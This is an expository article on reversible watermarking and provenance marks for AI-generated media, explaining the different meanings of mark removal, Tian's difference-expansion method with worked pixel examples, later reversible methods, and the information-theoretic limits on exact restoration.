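# Reversible Watermarks and Provenance Marks on AI-Generated Media: Can a Mark Be Removed Without a Trace?

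## What does it mean to remove a watermark completely?

A digital watermark is a signal hidden in an image, text or sound recording so that a program can find it later. An early use was copyright protection. Companies that run generative AI models now use watermarks for provenance, meaning evidence of where content came from. *Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the harm these watermarks are meant to limit. In May 2023, a verified Twitter account called Bloomberg Feed posted a synthetic picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, several authoritative outlets shared it, and the stock market briefly moved.

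Whoever posts such a picture has a reason to remove the watermark first, but other people have innocent reasons to remove one. *Reversible Data Embedding Using a Difference Expansion* (Tian, 2003) gives the example of medical and military images, where even a very slight change in pixel values may be unwelcome and users always need access to the raw data. A hospital would therefore not accept the same result as a forger.

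The *carrier* is the original image, text or sound before it is marked. The *payload* is the data in the mark, measured in bits. One bit is enough to indicate that a particular model made a picture, while a longer payload can also identify the user who asked for it. The *key* is a secret that the marker and the detector share. The *detector* is a program that takes a candidate item and the key, computes a score, and reports a mark if the score passes a threshold.

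### Marks added afterwards and marks built in

A *post-hoc mark* is added to a finished carrier. In a simple version, a program follows a secret pattern to make half of a photograph's pixels one step brighter and the other half one step darker, a change too small to see. The detector compares the picture with the pattern and checks whether they agree more often than they would by chance. The open-source image generator Stable Diffusion has used a more elaborate post-hoc mark called DwtDct, which *MarkDiffusion* (2025) classes as a method that alters an image's frequency components (its coarse and fine patterns of brightness) instead of single pixels.

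An *in-generation mark* works by steering the random choices from which a model builds its output. Yang and colleagues' Gaussian Shading does this for diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which start from a grid of random numbers, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and remove the noise in steps until a picture is left. Normally the sign and size of each number are both random. In the simplest setting of Gaussian Shading, a program copies the payload many times across the grid and encrypts the copies with the key, which makes their bits look random. Each encrypted bit then sets the sign of one number, while the size stays random. Since positive and negative signs are equally likely in an unmarked grid too, the marked grid looks like any other. To find the mark, the key-holder runs the model approximately backwards from picture to grid, reads the signs, decrypts them and takes a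 majority vote among the copies.

Unlike the photograph in the plain example, the Gaussian Shading picture has no carrier, because without the mark the signs would have been chosen at random and the model would have produced a different picture.

Post-hoc and in-generation marks are both in use, and opinions differ on which is better. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) faults post-hoc marks as highly susceptible to distortion and attack. Industry has nevertheless leaned towards them, according to *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026), because in-generation methods are hard to fit into existing infrastructure. Text can be marked post hoc too. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) examines a method in which a language model rewords existing text and embeds the mark in its choice of words.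 Text marked this way has a carrier, which is the wording before the paraphrase.

### Entropy, distance and false alarms

An in-generation mark relies on randomness in the model's output. *Entropy* measures this randomness as the average unpredictability of an outcome, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has about 0.88, and a two-headed coin has none. A model that always gives the same output also has zero entropy. Any mark on that output would be detectable because, as *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains, the only distribution that looks the same as a fixed text is that text itself. Computer code leaves a model less freedom than fiction does, so *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) predicts weaker marks on generated code than on generated stories.

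*Total variation distance* is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0.2 for one toss each of the fair coin and the 70% coin, which is the gap in the probability of heads, and about 0.96 for a hundred tosses of each. A bias that is hard to see in one toss becomes obvious over many, which matters for files that contain thousands of pixels or words.

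The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent items that a test wrongly flags. Suppose a test calls a coin loaded when it shows nine or more heads in ten tosses. It will wrongly flag 11 fair coins in 1,024, about 1%, and catch only about 15% of coins loaded to land heads 70% of the time. Every detector in this field involves a similar trade-off between false positives and missed detections, so a detection rate means little without its false-positive rate.

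### Five things that "removed" can mean

Suppose that somebody runs a marked item through a removal program and declares the mark gone. The claim could be any of these:

| Meaning | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Silent detector | The detector's score for this item stays below the threshold. |
| Exact restoration | Every pixel, character or sound sample equals the carrier's, so there must have been a carrier. |
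| Clean distribution | Outputs appear with the same probabilities as when no mark is applied. |
| Forensic stealth | No efficient test can tell the outputs from ordinary unmarked releases. |
| No generator trace | Nothing in the content shows that a model made it. |

The least demanding requirement is that the detector no longer finds the mark. Replacing the picture with a blank grey square would meet it, so researchers normally also require the result to stay close to the marked picture. Even a result that meets both conditions may differ from the carrier. Suppose that one pixel in the photograph with the secret pattern already had the maximum brightness of 255 before marking. The marking program could not raise it to 256, so it left the pixel unchanged. Someone who knows the pattern and subtracts it will stop the detector from finding the mark, but will also lower that pixel to 254, so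 the carrier is not exactly restored.

Removing a watermark can also leave a *removal trace*, which is statistical evidence that the content has been through a removal process. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) trained a separate detector for each of six removal programs. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, these detectors recognised at least 99% of the programs' outputs. A forger whose picture carries a removal trace has evaded the watermark detector but still cannot pass the picture off as ordinary.

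Exact restoration is the strictest condition on a single file, and meeting it also meets most of the others. If every output equals its carrier, the outputs have the same distribution as the carriers, and no test of the file can show that a mark was added and removed. The watermark detector flags restored files only at its usual false-alarm rate. Exact restoration does not remove the *generator trace*, the statistical evidence that a model made the content. If a company adds a post-hoc mark to an AI picture and later removes it perfectly, the result is the model's original picture, including any flaws by which a classifier could recognise it.

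The *clean distribution* is the set of probabilities with which outputs appear when no mark is applied. It describes a process, so a single file cannot show whether the process matches it, just as one toss cannot show that a coin is fair. A provider can easily match it by switching the mark off and generating again from the same prompt, but the result is a new picture, so nothing has been restored.

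Outputs can follow the clean distribution and still trigger the detector. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) presents text marks with this property. Averaged over all possible keys, each marked text has exactly the probability that the unmarked model would give it, which makes these *distribution-preserving marks*. But anyone who holds the key in use can see that the text fits it far better than unmarked text would. Removal is complete only if the outputs follow the clean distribution with that key held fixed. The detector can then fire no more often than its false-positive rate.

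Forensic stealth is a slightly weaker requirement than matching the clean distribution. Goonatilake and Ateniese define it through a game in which a defender sees an image, chosen by coin toss to be either an output of the removal program or a clean release, and guesses which it is. The defender knows the program and has labelled samples of both kinds. The removal is stealthy if no efficient defender can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. Because the definition covers only efficient defenders, outputs can pass every feasible test without following the clean distribution. For example, a cipher that stretches a 256-bit key into a million bits can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings, so the total variation distance between its output and a million fair coin tosses is almost 1, yet no known practical test tells the two apart.

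Removing every trace of the generator can conflict with matching the model's unmarked output. Someone who reads a marked AI essay and rewrites it from scratch defeats the watermark detector and may well leave nothing that points to a model. But the essay now follows the writer's habits instead of the model's distribution. It would be stealthy among human essays but might stand out among unmarked AI ones. Conversely, a removal that perfectly reproduces the distribution of unmarked output also reproduces every statistical peculiarity of the model. Detectors that look for such peculiarities don't need the provider's cooperation, as Kuditipudi and colleagues note, but they offer no advance guarantee on their false-positive rate.

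### Key-holders and outsiders

Who does the removing matters as much as what counts as success. Voloshynovskiy, Koval and colleagues (2009), in *Partially reversible data hiding with pure message communications over state-dependent channels*, worked this out for a simplified world in which the carrier X and the watermark W are independent bell-curve noise. The outsider sees only the marked signal Y = X + W. The best available estimate of the carrier is Y scaled down a little, and its average squared error is

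σ_X² σ_W² / (σ_X² + σ_W²),

where σ_X² and σ_W² are the variances (the average squared sizes) of carrier and watermark. If these are 100 and 1, the error is about 0.99. Leaving the marked signal alone would have given an error of 1. So the outsider gains about one percent for the effort and cannot reach zero, even when nothing has disturbed the signal since marking. Real images are more predictable than noise, and an outsider with a good model of them could probably do better than this, though an exact recovery would still take some further information.

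The key-holder has that information. In the scheme that Voloshynovskiy and colleagues studied, the key selects a list of codewords, and the decoder can find in it the codeword U that the marker used. The marker had set the watermark to W = U − αX, where α is a number fixed in the design. Substituting gives Y = (1 − α)X + U, and therefore

X = (Y − U) / (1 − α), provided that α is not 1.

With α = 0.5, a carrier value of 10 and a codeword value of 6, the watermark is 1 and the marked value is 11. The key-holder computes (11 − 6) / 0.5 and recovers the carrier value of 10 exactly. Noise prevents exact recovery. If α is chosen to maximize the payload that survives the expected noise, the key-holder's best estimate of the carrier is no better than the outsider's.

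An outsider who only wants the detector to miss the mark is in a much stronger position. Miller, in *Is Asymmetric Watermarking Necessary or Sufficient?*, describes attacks that use knowledge of the detector to find the nearest item it doesn't flag. The result can be closer to the carrier than the marked item was, without being identical to it. The line between insider and outsider is also less firm than the word "key" implies. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* criticizes modern detectors for having no concept of a key, and in such a system the closest thing to a key-holder is whoever has the detector. With an in-generation mark, even the true key-holder has no carrier to compute, since the key to a Gaussian Shading picture gives the signs that the mark fixed but not the picture that random signs would have produced.

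### What "reversible" has meant

In the watermarking literature, "reversible" has meant that a key-holder or other authorised party can restore the original exactly. In Tian's definition, which is typical, that party decodes the payload and also returns the image to its original state. Tian also calls this "lossless", and a note on terminology in *Lossless data embedding for all image formats* (2002) adds "erasable", "removable", "invertible" and "distortion-free". The usage is still current. *A Survey on Reversible Data Hiding for Uncompressed Images* (2024) sorts the field into five classic frameworks, including difference expansion, which doubles the difference between two pixels to make room for a bit. The "partially reversible" in Voloshynovskiy and colleagues' title refers to a looser standard, which requires a good estimate of the carrier rather than exact restoration.

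The synonyms have since taken on other meanings. Kuditipudi and colleagues use "distortion-free" to mean that the mark preserves the clean distribution, averaged over keys. Yang and colleagues call Gaussian Shading "performance-lossless" because no efficient test without the key can tell its pictures from unmarked ones. That makes it an *undetectable mark*, but the method does not recover an unmarked carrier. In practice, the claim also requires a separate key for every image, as *Gaussian Shading++* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, acknowledges.

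The opposite terms are also used inconsistently. Miller calls a mark "irreversible" if even someone with full access to the keys cannot remove it, where removal means that the detector no longer finds the mark. He knew of no system that achieved this. *Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?* uses "non-invertible" for ownership disputes in which a rival uses a counterfeit watermarking scheme to claim someone else's marked image. None of these definitions involves forensic stealth or the absence of a generator trace.

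## How does difference expansion give back the original image bit for bit?

Difference expansion can restore an image exactly because every arithmetic step has an exact inverse and the marked image holds everything the decoder needs to reverse them. Jun Tian described the method for greyscale images, in which each pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A program can apply it to a colour image one colour component at a time.

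### Making room for the payload

Suppose a program overwrites the lowest binary digit of every pixel with payload. No pixel changes by more than one step, so nobody will see the difference, but the old digits are gone. To restore the image, the program has to keep a copy of them, and a copy stored in the image takes up all the room the overwriting gained.

Early inventors got around this with compression. The oldest reference Tian could find is Barton's patent *Method and apparatus for embedding authentication information within digital data*, filed in 1994. Barton's method compresses the old digits and stores the compressed copy with the payload. If 1,000 old digits compress to 900, the remaining 100 places can hold new data. But the lowest digits of a photograph are close to random noise and compress poorly. Overwriting higher digits as well would make more room but significantly distort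 the image, as Fu (2026) points out in *Reversible Data Hiding of Images Based on Plaintext Domains*.

*Lossless recovery of an original image containing embedded data* (Honsinger, Jones and colleagues, 2001), a patent granted to Eastman Kodak, describes a different method. The decoder reads the payload, rebuilds the pattern that the encoder added, and subtracts it. Plain subtraction would give the wrong value at pixels that were already at 255, so the method uses arithmetic that wraps around, in which 255 plus 1 gives 0 and 0 minus 1 gives 255. This is exactly reversible, but white areas may contain black specks until the decoder removes the mark.

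*Lossless Data Embedding* (Fridrich, Goljan and Du, 2002) presented methods for uncompressed files and for JPEG. Its high-capacity technique stores the message in the status of small groups of pixels instead of single pixels. Like several other methods of the time, it still depends on compressing the original values to free space.

Tian's method instead gains space by adding a binary digit to the difference between neighbouring pixels, without overwriting an existing digit. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so their difference is small and can take another digit without becoming very large.

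### One bit in one pair of pixels

The encoder takes two neighbouring pixels, x and y, and computes their average and their difference:

l = ⌊(x + y) / 2⌋ and h = x − y,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. The inverse is

x = l + ⌊(h + 1) / 2⌋ and y = l − ⌊h / 2⌋.

Rounding the average down discards a half whenever x + y is odd. The pair is still recoverable because h = x − y is odd in exactly the same cases, so whether h is odd shows whether a half was discarded. Pixel pairs (x, y) and pairs (l, h) therefore correspond one to one.

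To store a bit b, which is 0 or 1, the encoder keeps l as it is and replaces h with

h′ = 2h + b.

Take the pixels 206 and 201 and the bit 1. The average is 407 / 2, rounded down to l = 203, and the difference is h = 5. Expansion gives h′ = 2 × 5 + 1 = 11, or in binary, 101 becomes 1011. The inverse transform then gives the marked pixels:

x′ = 203 + ⌊12 / 2⌋ = 209 and y′ = 203 − ⌊11 / 2⌋ = 198.

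The decoder starts from 209 and 198. Their average, 407 / 2 rounded down, is 203, and their difference is 11. Since 11 is odd, the stored bit was 1. Halving 11 and rounding down gives h = 5, and the inverse transform returns the original values, 203 + 3 = 206 and 203 − 2 = 201.

Storing a 0 would also have changed the pixels, to 208 and 198, because the encoder doubles the difference whichever bit it adds. Each pixel moves by about half of the original difference, so expansion distorts smooth areas such as sky or skin only slightly and sharp edges much more.

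### Pairs without enough room

The method cannot work at some edges. *Reversible Watermarking* (Tian and Decker, 2003), a patent application for the same family of methods, gives the example of the pixels 105 and 22. Their average is 63 and their difference is 83. Storing a 0 would double the difference to 166 and produce the pixels 146 and −20, but a pixel cannot have a negative value.

Both pixels stay between 0 and 255 as long as

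|h| ≤ min(2(255 − l), 2l + 1).

The first limit matters for bright pairs, which might pass 255, and the second for dark pairs, which might fall below 0. Tian uses this condition to define two properties of a difference:

- A difference is *expandable* if 2h + b meets the condition for both b = 0 and b = 1. The encoder can then add a digit, whatever the digit is.
- A difference is *changeable* if 2⌊h / 2⌋ + b meets the condition for both b = 0 and b = 1. The encoder can then overwrite the lowest digit of the difference, whatever it writes there.

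Every expandable difference is also changeable, but some changeable differences are not expandable. For example, the pixels 254 and 250 have an average of 252 and a difference of 4. The largest difference permitted at that average is 2 × (255 − 252) = 6. Expansion would produce 8 or 9, so the difference is not expandable. Even a difference of 8 would require the brighter pixel to be 256, which is above the maximum of 255. Overwriting the lowest binary digit produces only 4 or 5, both within the limit, so the difference is changeable. A difference of 5 gives the valid pixels 255 and 250.

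Some differences are not even changeable. The average of 255 and 253 is 254, which limits the difference to 2. The difference is already 2, so overwriting its lowest binary digit with a 1 would make it 3, which is over the limit.

### What the encoder stores

The decoder needs to know which pairs the encoder expanded, and it cannot find out by testing the marked pairs for expandability. For example, the pair (218, 188) is expandable, with an average of 203, a difference of 30 and a limit of 104. After the encoder stores a 0, the pair becomes (233, 173), with a difference of 60. Doubling that again would give 120, which exceeds the limit, so the marked pair is no longer expandable. The encoder therefore has to store in the image a list of the pairs it expanded, and the decoder must find that list before it knows which pairs were expandable.

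Tian's solution is to store something in every changeable pair, whether or not the encoder expands it. First the encoder divides the image into pairs and sorts their differences into four sets:

- EZ contains the expandable differences equal to 0 or −1.
- EN contains all other expandable differences.
- CN contains the differences that are changeable but not expandable.
- NC contains the differences that are not changeable.

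The encoder expands all of EZ and as much of EN as the payload requires. To choose from EN, it can, for example, expand only differences below a threshold, because expanding small differences distorts the picture least. It overwrites the lowest digit of each difference in CN and the rest of EN, and leaves NC unchanged.

Next the encoder makes the *location map*, which has one binary digit per pair, set to 1 if the encoder expands the pair and 0 if it does not. A 512×512 image needs 131,072 digits, which would use up all the available space if stored uncompressed. Tian and Decker found that natural greyscale images generally have over 99% expandable differences, so if the encoder expands them all, the map consists almost entirely of ones. The encoder compresses it with JBIG2, a standard for black-and-white images, or with a simpler code that records the lengths of runs of identical digits.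 Guangsen Tian tested Jun Tian's method in a master's thesis, *Difference-expansion based reversible data hiding and its steganalysis* (2005), and reports that such maps normally shrink about 200-fold, which would reduce the 131,072 digits to roughly 650.

The encoder also saves the old lowest digits it will overwrite in the rest of EN and in CN. These pairs add no net room, because each can hold one digit and has one old digit to save. The expanded pairs supply the room for the payload and the map.

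Differences of 1 and −2 are exceptions because the encoder doesn't need to save their old lowest digits. Overwriting the lowest digit of a 1 gives 0 or 1. If the decoder finds either value in an unexpanded pair, the original must have been 1, because the encoder expands every changeable 0. The decoder recovers −2 in the same way, because the encoder also expands every changeable −1.

Finally, the encoder computes a *hash* of the original image, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if even one pixel changes. It joins the compressed map, the saved digits and the payload, which includes the hash, into one stream of bits and writes it into the changeable pairs in a fixed order. The table shows what happens to five pairs, using arbitrary bits.

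| Original pair | l | h | Limit on h | Set | Map | Stored bit | Marked pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (206, 201) | 203 | 5 | 104 | EN, expanded | 1 | 1 | (209, 198) |
| (100, 100) | 100 | 0 | 201 | EZ | 1 | 1 | (101, 100) |
| (254, 250) | 252 | 4 | 6 | CN | 0 | 1 | (255, 250) |
| (255, 254) | 254 | 1 | 2 | CN | 0 | 0 | (254, 254) |
| (255, 253) | 254 | 2 | 2 | NC | 0 | none | (255, 253) |

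### How the decoder finds its way back

The decoder pairs the pixels as the encoder did and computes each pair's average and difference. It then tests which differences are changeable and collects their lowest digits, which form the stream. This works only if the marked image has exactly the same changeable pairs as the original.

It does, for reasons that are easy to check. The encoder never alters an average, so the limit for each pair stays the same. There are then only three cases:

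- If the encoder overwrote the lowest digit of h, the value of ⌊h / 2⌋ is the same as before. The test for changeability uses only that value and the limit, so it gives the same answer.
- If the encoder expanded h to h′ = 2h + b, then ⌊h′ / 2⌋ = h. Testing whether h′ is changeable now means asking whether 2h + 0 and 2h + 1 are within the limit. That was the condition for expanding h in the first place, so the answer is yes.
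- If h was not changeable, the encoder left it alone, and it is still not changeable.

The decoder unpacks the location map from the stream. A marker at the end of the map shows where the saved digits begin. The decoder then goes through the pairs again. Where the map has a 1, it halves the difference and rounds down. Where the map has a 0 and the pair is changeable, it puts back the saved digit or applies the rule for 1 and −2. In the table, the marked pair (255, 250) has a difference of 5 and a saved digit of 0, so the original difference was 4. The marked pair (254, 254) has a difference of 0 and a 0 in the map, so the original difference was 1. The rest of the stream is the payload.

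In the last step the decoder rebuilds the pixels, computes the hash of the result and compares it with the stored hash. If they match, the restored image is the original, pixel by pixel. (Two different images could in theory share a hash, but with the 256-bit function that Tian and Decker suggest, an accidental match is too unlikely to matter.)

None of these steps needs a secret, so anyone who knows how the encoder formed and ordered the pairs can restore the image. For security, Tian suggests encrypting the stream or choosing the pairs with a key, but does not develop either idea. Encryption alone gives limited protection, because halving an expanded difference recovers the original difference whatever the stored bit was. An outsider who knows the pairing could therefore undo most of the mark without decrypting anything, if the payload was large enough for the encoder to expand nearly every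 pair. A secret pairing would make that harder.

### Results on a test image

Tian tried the method on several standard pictures, including "Lena", a 512×512 portrait that image researchers have long used for comparisons. To measure the damage done by embedding, the field uses the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared change per pixel. Higher values mean less damage. At 44 dB the typical change is about 1.6 grey levels, and Tian considers the loss of quality almost imperceptible. At 36 dB it is about 4 levels, and at 16 dB about 40.

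Jun Tian shows the "Lena" image with payloads of 39,566 bits (0.15 bits per pixel), 141,493 bits (0.54) and 516,794 bits (1.97). When Guangsen Tian repeated the experiment, the PSNR was 44.20 dB with 39,509 bits and 35.94 dB with 128,390 bits. Jun Tian's largest payload lowered the PSNR to about 16 dB. The image is severely damaged at that level, though its subject is still recognisable, and the decoder can still restore the original exactly.

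A single pass cannot reach half a bit per pixel, because a pair holds only one bit. For the two larger payloads, the encoder has to mark the image more than once, for example pairing the pixels horizontally the first time and vertically the second. It puts a 16-bit header in front of each stream to record how it formed the pairs in the previous pass. The decoder removes the last layer first and continues until it finds a header of zero. Because the averages never change, the doubly or triply marked image looks almost the same as the original when reduced to half size. Tian could see no difference at that size even for the 16 dB version.

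At equal payloads, the marked "Lena" was 2 to 3 dB better than with the technique of Fridrich and colleagues or with a rival method that compresses rounding residues. The choice of image matters at least as much as the method. Guangsen Tian stored 124,121 bits in "Baboon", a furry close-up, at only 25.27 dB, over 10 dB worse than a slightly larger payload in "Lena". Neighbouring pixels in fur differ more, so doubling their differences distorts the image more.

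A program may easily detect a mark that people overlook. When the encoder stores random bits, about half of the pairs whose difference was 0 end up with a difference of 1. Zeros and ones become about equally common, which is not normal in a photograph. Guangsen Tian measured what share of each picture's differences fell into each of twelve ranges and fed those shares to a statistical classifier. In experiments with 1,096 images, the classifier told marked pictures from unmarked ones about 99% of the time. Once the decoder has restored the image, there is no mark left for such a detector to find.

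### Why a later change defeats restoration

All the stored bits sit in the lowest digits of differences, so even a tiny change to a pixel can alter them. Suppose someone brightens one pixel of the marked pair (209, 198) by a single step, so that the pair becomes (210, 198). The average is now 204 and the difference 12. The decoder reads a 0 where the encoder wrote a 1, and restores (207, 201) instead of (206, 201).

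Such an error can spread far beyond the pair. If the wrong bit belongs to the compressed location map, the decoder may misread much of the map and halve the wrong differences. A change can also make a pair unchangeable. If the marked pair (255, 250) becomes (255, 251), the average rises to 253 and the limit drops to 4, so the decoder skips the pair and reads every later bit one place too early.

Lossy compression makes small changes of this kind all over the image. JPEG compression rounds the frequency components of each small block, so many pixel values are slightly different after decompression. The decoder will then most likely find a contradiction, such as a map that lists an unchangeable pair as expanded. If it gets to the end, the hashes will not match. In either case, Tian's decoder reports that the image is not authentic and restores nothing.

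Tian presents this fragility partly as a useful feature. If the encoder stores a *message authentication code*, a fingerprint that only a key-holder can compute, a successful restoration also shows that nobody has altered the image since it was marked. A hospital that keeps its files intact can therefore recover the original scan and verify it in the same operation. But the mark is of little use on a picture uploaded to a website that recompresses images.

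This weakness is common among reversible methods. In *Lossless data embedding*, Kalker and Willems observe that with many such methods, the slightest modification prevents recovery of both the original and the payload. Tian and Decker proposed partial remedies, such as marking separate tiles of the image so that the mark can survive cropping. They also accepted that the distorted parts of an image may not be exactly recoverable. More recent work, such as *Deep Robust Reversible Watermarking* (2025), uses neural networks to look for reversible marks that withstand distortion.

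### Later methods

Later researchers mostly tried to reduce the two main problems with difference expansion, the large changes to some pixels and the location map. Fu notes that in a picture with complex texture, the compressed map may be larger than the total capacity, and the method then fails. In *A novel difference expansion transform for reversible data embedding*, Kim, Sachnev and colleagues kept the basic technique but simplified the map and redefined which differences count as expandable, which gave more capacity at the same distortion.

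*Reversible data hiding* (2003) introduced *histogram shifting*, which does not use pixel pairs. The encoder counts the pixels at each grey level and looks for the most common level and an empty one. Suppose level 100 is the most common and level 180 is empty. The encoder adds one to every pixel with a value from 101 to 179, which leaves level 101 empty. It then stores one bit in each pixel at 100, leaving the pixel unchanged for a 0 or raising it to 101 for a 1. The decoder reads the bits from the pixels at 100 and 101, sets those pixels back to 100, and subtracts one from every pixel with a value from 102 to 180.

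No pixel changes by more than one level, so the mean squared error cannot exceed 1 and the PSNR cannot fall below 48.13 dB. That is much higher than the PSNR of the "Lena" image under difference expansion. In exchange, a single pass can store only as many bits as there are pixels at the most common level.

*Reversible watermarking by prediction-error expansion* (2004) applies Tian's doubling to prediction errors instead of differences between two neighbours. The encoder predicts each pixel from those around it and expands the error. If the surrounding pixels average 101 and the pixel is 103, the error is 2. To store a 1, the encoder doubles the error and adds 1, which makes the error 5 and the pixel 106. A decoder that makes the same prediction finds the error of 5, reads the 1, and returns the pixel to 103. Several neighbours usually predict a pixel better than one does, so the errors are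 smaller and doubling them distorts the image less. Each pixel can also carry its own bit, which according to Fu raises the theoretical limit for one pass from half a bit per pixel to one.

The decoder must be able to repeat each prediction exactly, even though the encoder has changed the image. One solution is to divide the pixels into "black" and "white" sets, like the squares of a chessboard. The encoder marks the white pixels using predictions from the unmarked black ones, then marks the black pixels using predictions from the white ones, which now carry data. The decoder works in reverse. It restores the black pixels first, while the white ones still have the values that the encoder used to predict them. It then restores the white pixels using predictions from the restored black ones.

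Researchers soon combined prediction with histogram shifting. *Non-Local Graph-Based Prediction for Reversible Data Hiding in Images* (Chang, Cheung and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical rule. A prediction error of 0 stays at 0 or becomes 1, depending on the bit, and an error of −1 stays at −1 or becomes −2. All other errors move one step away from zero to make room and carry no data. No pixel changes by more than 1, so only pixels at 0 or 255 can overflow. The encoder moves 0 to 1 and 255 to 254 in advance, and needs a map only to distinguish these pixels from those that were already at 1 or 254. Most images contain few such pixels, so the map compresses well.

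Chang and colleagues called prediction-error expansion the most popular approach at the time. Its performance depends largely on how accurate the predictions are. Their predictor, which searches the neighbourhood for a similar patch, improved the PSNR by up to 2.81 dB over an earlier chessboard method on four test images with small payloads.

Another descendant, *pixel-value ordering*, uses the second-brightest pixel in a small block to predict the brightest. If the brightest is exactly one step above it, the encoder stores a bit by either leaving the brightest pixel alone or raising it by one. If the gap is larger, the encoder raises the brightest pixel by one without storing anything, and if there is no gap it changes nothing. The brightest pixel remains the brightest in every case, so the decoder can find it. This ordering serves the same purpose as Tian's set of changeable pairs. *An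 Improved Reversible Data Hiding Algorithm Based on Reconstructed Mapping for PVO-k* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) reports that the basic version held 20,591 bits in "Lena" and the paper's extended version held 23,822. Both hold far less than difference expansion can, because these methods give up capacity to keep the changes small.

Difference expansion is now mainly a foundation for other methods. *Complex domain approach for reversible data hiding and homomorphic encryption* (2025) still lists it beside histogram shifting and prediction-error expansion, and describes how all three struggle to hide data in a lone number. Such a number has no similar neighbour to supply spare room, so a reversible method typically has to make it longer. For images, Fu judges that the trade-off between payload and distortion is already close to its theoretical limit, though the review offers no measurements of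 its own.

Work on the remaining gap now uses learned predictors. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a scheme in which a neural network predicts the pixels and the encoder adapts the embedding to those predictions. Other researchers have moved on to different conditions. *Robust Reversible Watermarking in Encrypted Images Based on Dual-MSBs Spiral Embedding* (2026), for example, uses an encrypted image as the carrier.

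## What does exact restoration cost?

Exact restoration takes up room that the payload could otherwise use. The decoder gets both the payload and the carrier out of one file, so the file has to hold enough information to specify both. Kalker and Willems worked out in 2002 how much room this leaves. If X is the carrier and Y the marked version, the payload is at most

H(Y) − H(X)

bits per symbol, where H(X) and H(Y) are the entropies of one carrier symbol and one marked symbol. A symbol can be a pixel, a letter or a binary digit.

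### Counting the marked copies

The limit follows from a counting argument. If a carrier has N symbols, each drawn independently from the same distribution, nearly all of the probability falls on about 2^(N·H(X)) typical strings. For example, 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time almost always give around 200 heads.

A payload of R bits per symbol can take 2^(N·R) values. Each combination of carrier and payload needs its own marked copy, because the decoder could not distinguish two combinations that shared one. The encoder therefore needs about 2^(N·H(X)) × 2^(N·R) different marked copies. Only about 2^(N·H(Y)) typical ones exist, so R cannot exceed H(Y) − H(X).

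*Coding Theorems for Reversible Embedding* (Willems and Kalker, 2003) proves that no method can beat the limit and that, for long enough carriers, some methods come as close to it as desired with a negligible chance of a decoding error.

If the carrier is a string of fair coin tosses, H(X) is 1 bit per symbol, the maximum for a binary symbol. Every string of that length is a possible carrier, so none is left over for marked copies and the reversible payload is zero. The lowest digits of a photograph are nearly as random, which is why early inventors gained so little by compressing them.

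Willems and Kalker consider a binary carrier in which each symbol is 1 with probability 0.2. Its entropy is 0.722 bits per symbol. The marked version can hold at most 1 bit per symbol, so the payload is at most 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits per symbol, or 278 bits in 1,000 symbols. To reach that limit, the encoder has to make ones and zeros equally common by turning about 300 of the 800 zeros into ones. If it may change only 100 symbols, the share of ones can rise to at most 0.3, and the limit drops to about 159 bits.

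An encoder that did not have to restore the carrier could overwrite all 1,000 symbols with 1,000 bits of data. Requiring exact restoration reduces this capacity by 722 bits, the size of the carrier after ideal compression, if the encoder may change any number of symbols.

Willems and Kalker also describe a construction that shows how restoration uses up capacity. The encoder splits a long carrier into blocks and marks each block without regard to restoring it. In the example, turning 300 of the 800 zeros into ones can store 763.5 bits per block, because there are many ways to choose which zeros to change. The marked block then has about 500 ones, and the decoder needs 485.5 bits to identify the 200 that were there originally. The encoder stores those bits in the next block, which leaves about 278 bits per block for the payload. This is the limit. The location map and saved digits in difference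 expansion serve the same purpose as these 485.5 bits.

For photographs, the payload is usually limited mainly by how much the picture may change. Suppose a greyscale picture with 8 bits per pixel compresses losslessly to 5. An encoder could store the compressed picture and fill the other 3 bits per pixel with payload, but the result would look like static. Keeping the marked version close to the carrier also keeps H(Y) close to H(X), which leaves little room for payload.

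Modern systems face the same kind of capacity limit. *VeriOrigin* (2026) describes a framework that combines provenance marks on images with lossless recovery. The decoder recomputes the change that a neural network made to the image and subtracts it. This requires auxiliary data, including the strength of the mark and a map of the pixels that overflowed. The decoder can restore the original exactly only if these data fit within the capacity of the reversible embedding method that stores them.

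### Restoration through noise

The limit so far assumes that the decoder receives the marked copy intact. If compression or some other disturbance turns Y into a noisy copy Z, the maximum payload falls to

I(Y;Z) − H(X).

I(Y;Z) is the *mutual information* between the two copies, the number of bits per symbol that knowing Z gives about Y. Without noise, Z determines Y, so I(Y;Z) equals H(Y), which gives the earlier formula.

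*Information Embedding with Reversible Stegotext* (Sumszyk and Steinberg, 2009) illustrates this with the fair-coin carrier. Noise that flips even a tiny fraction of the symbols brings I(Y;Z) below 1 bit, while H(X) is exactly 1 bit. The limit is then negative, so exact restoration is impossible even with no payload.

The carrier with 20% ones can tolerate only a little noise. If noise flips 1% of the symbols, I(Y;Z) is at most 0.919 bits per symbol, and the payload limit falls from 278 bits per 1,000 symbols to about 197. At 5% noise, I(Y;Z) is at most 0.714 bits, slightly less than the carrier's 0.722, so no scheme can guarantee exact restoration. An ordinary watermark could still get through easily, because the encoder could use all 0.714 bits per symbol for the payload if changes to the carrier did not matter.

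Durable marks normally rely on repetition. A 100-bit payload is small enough for an encoder to spread many copies of it across a picture, and a few will survive. The carrier is far too large to repeat this way, and it includes the lowest digits of every pixel, which lossy compression is most likely to alter.

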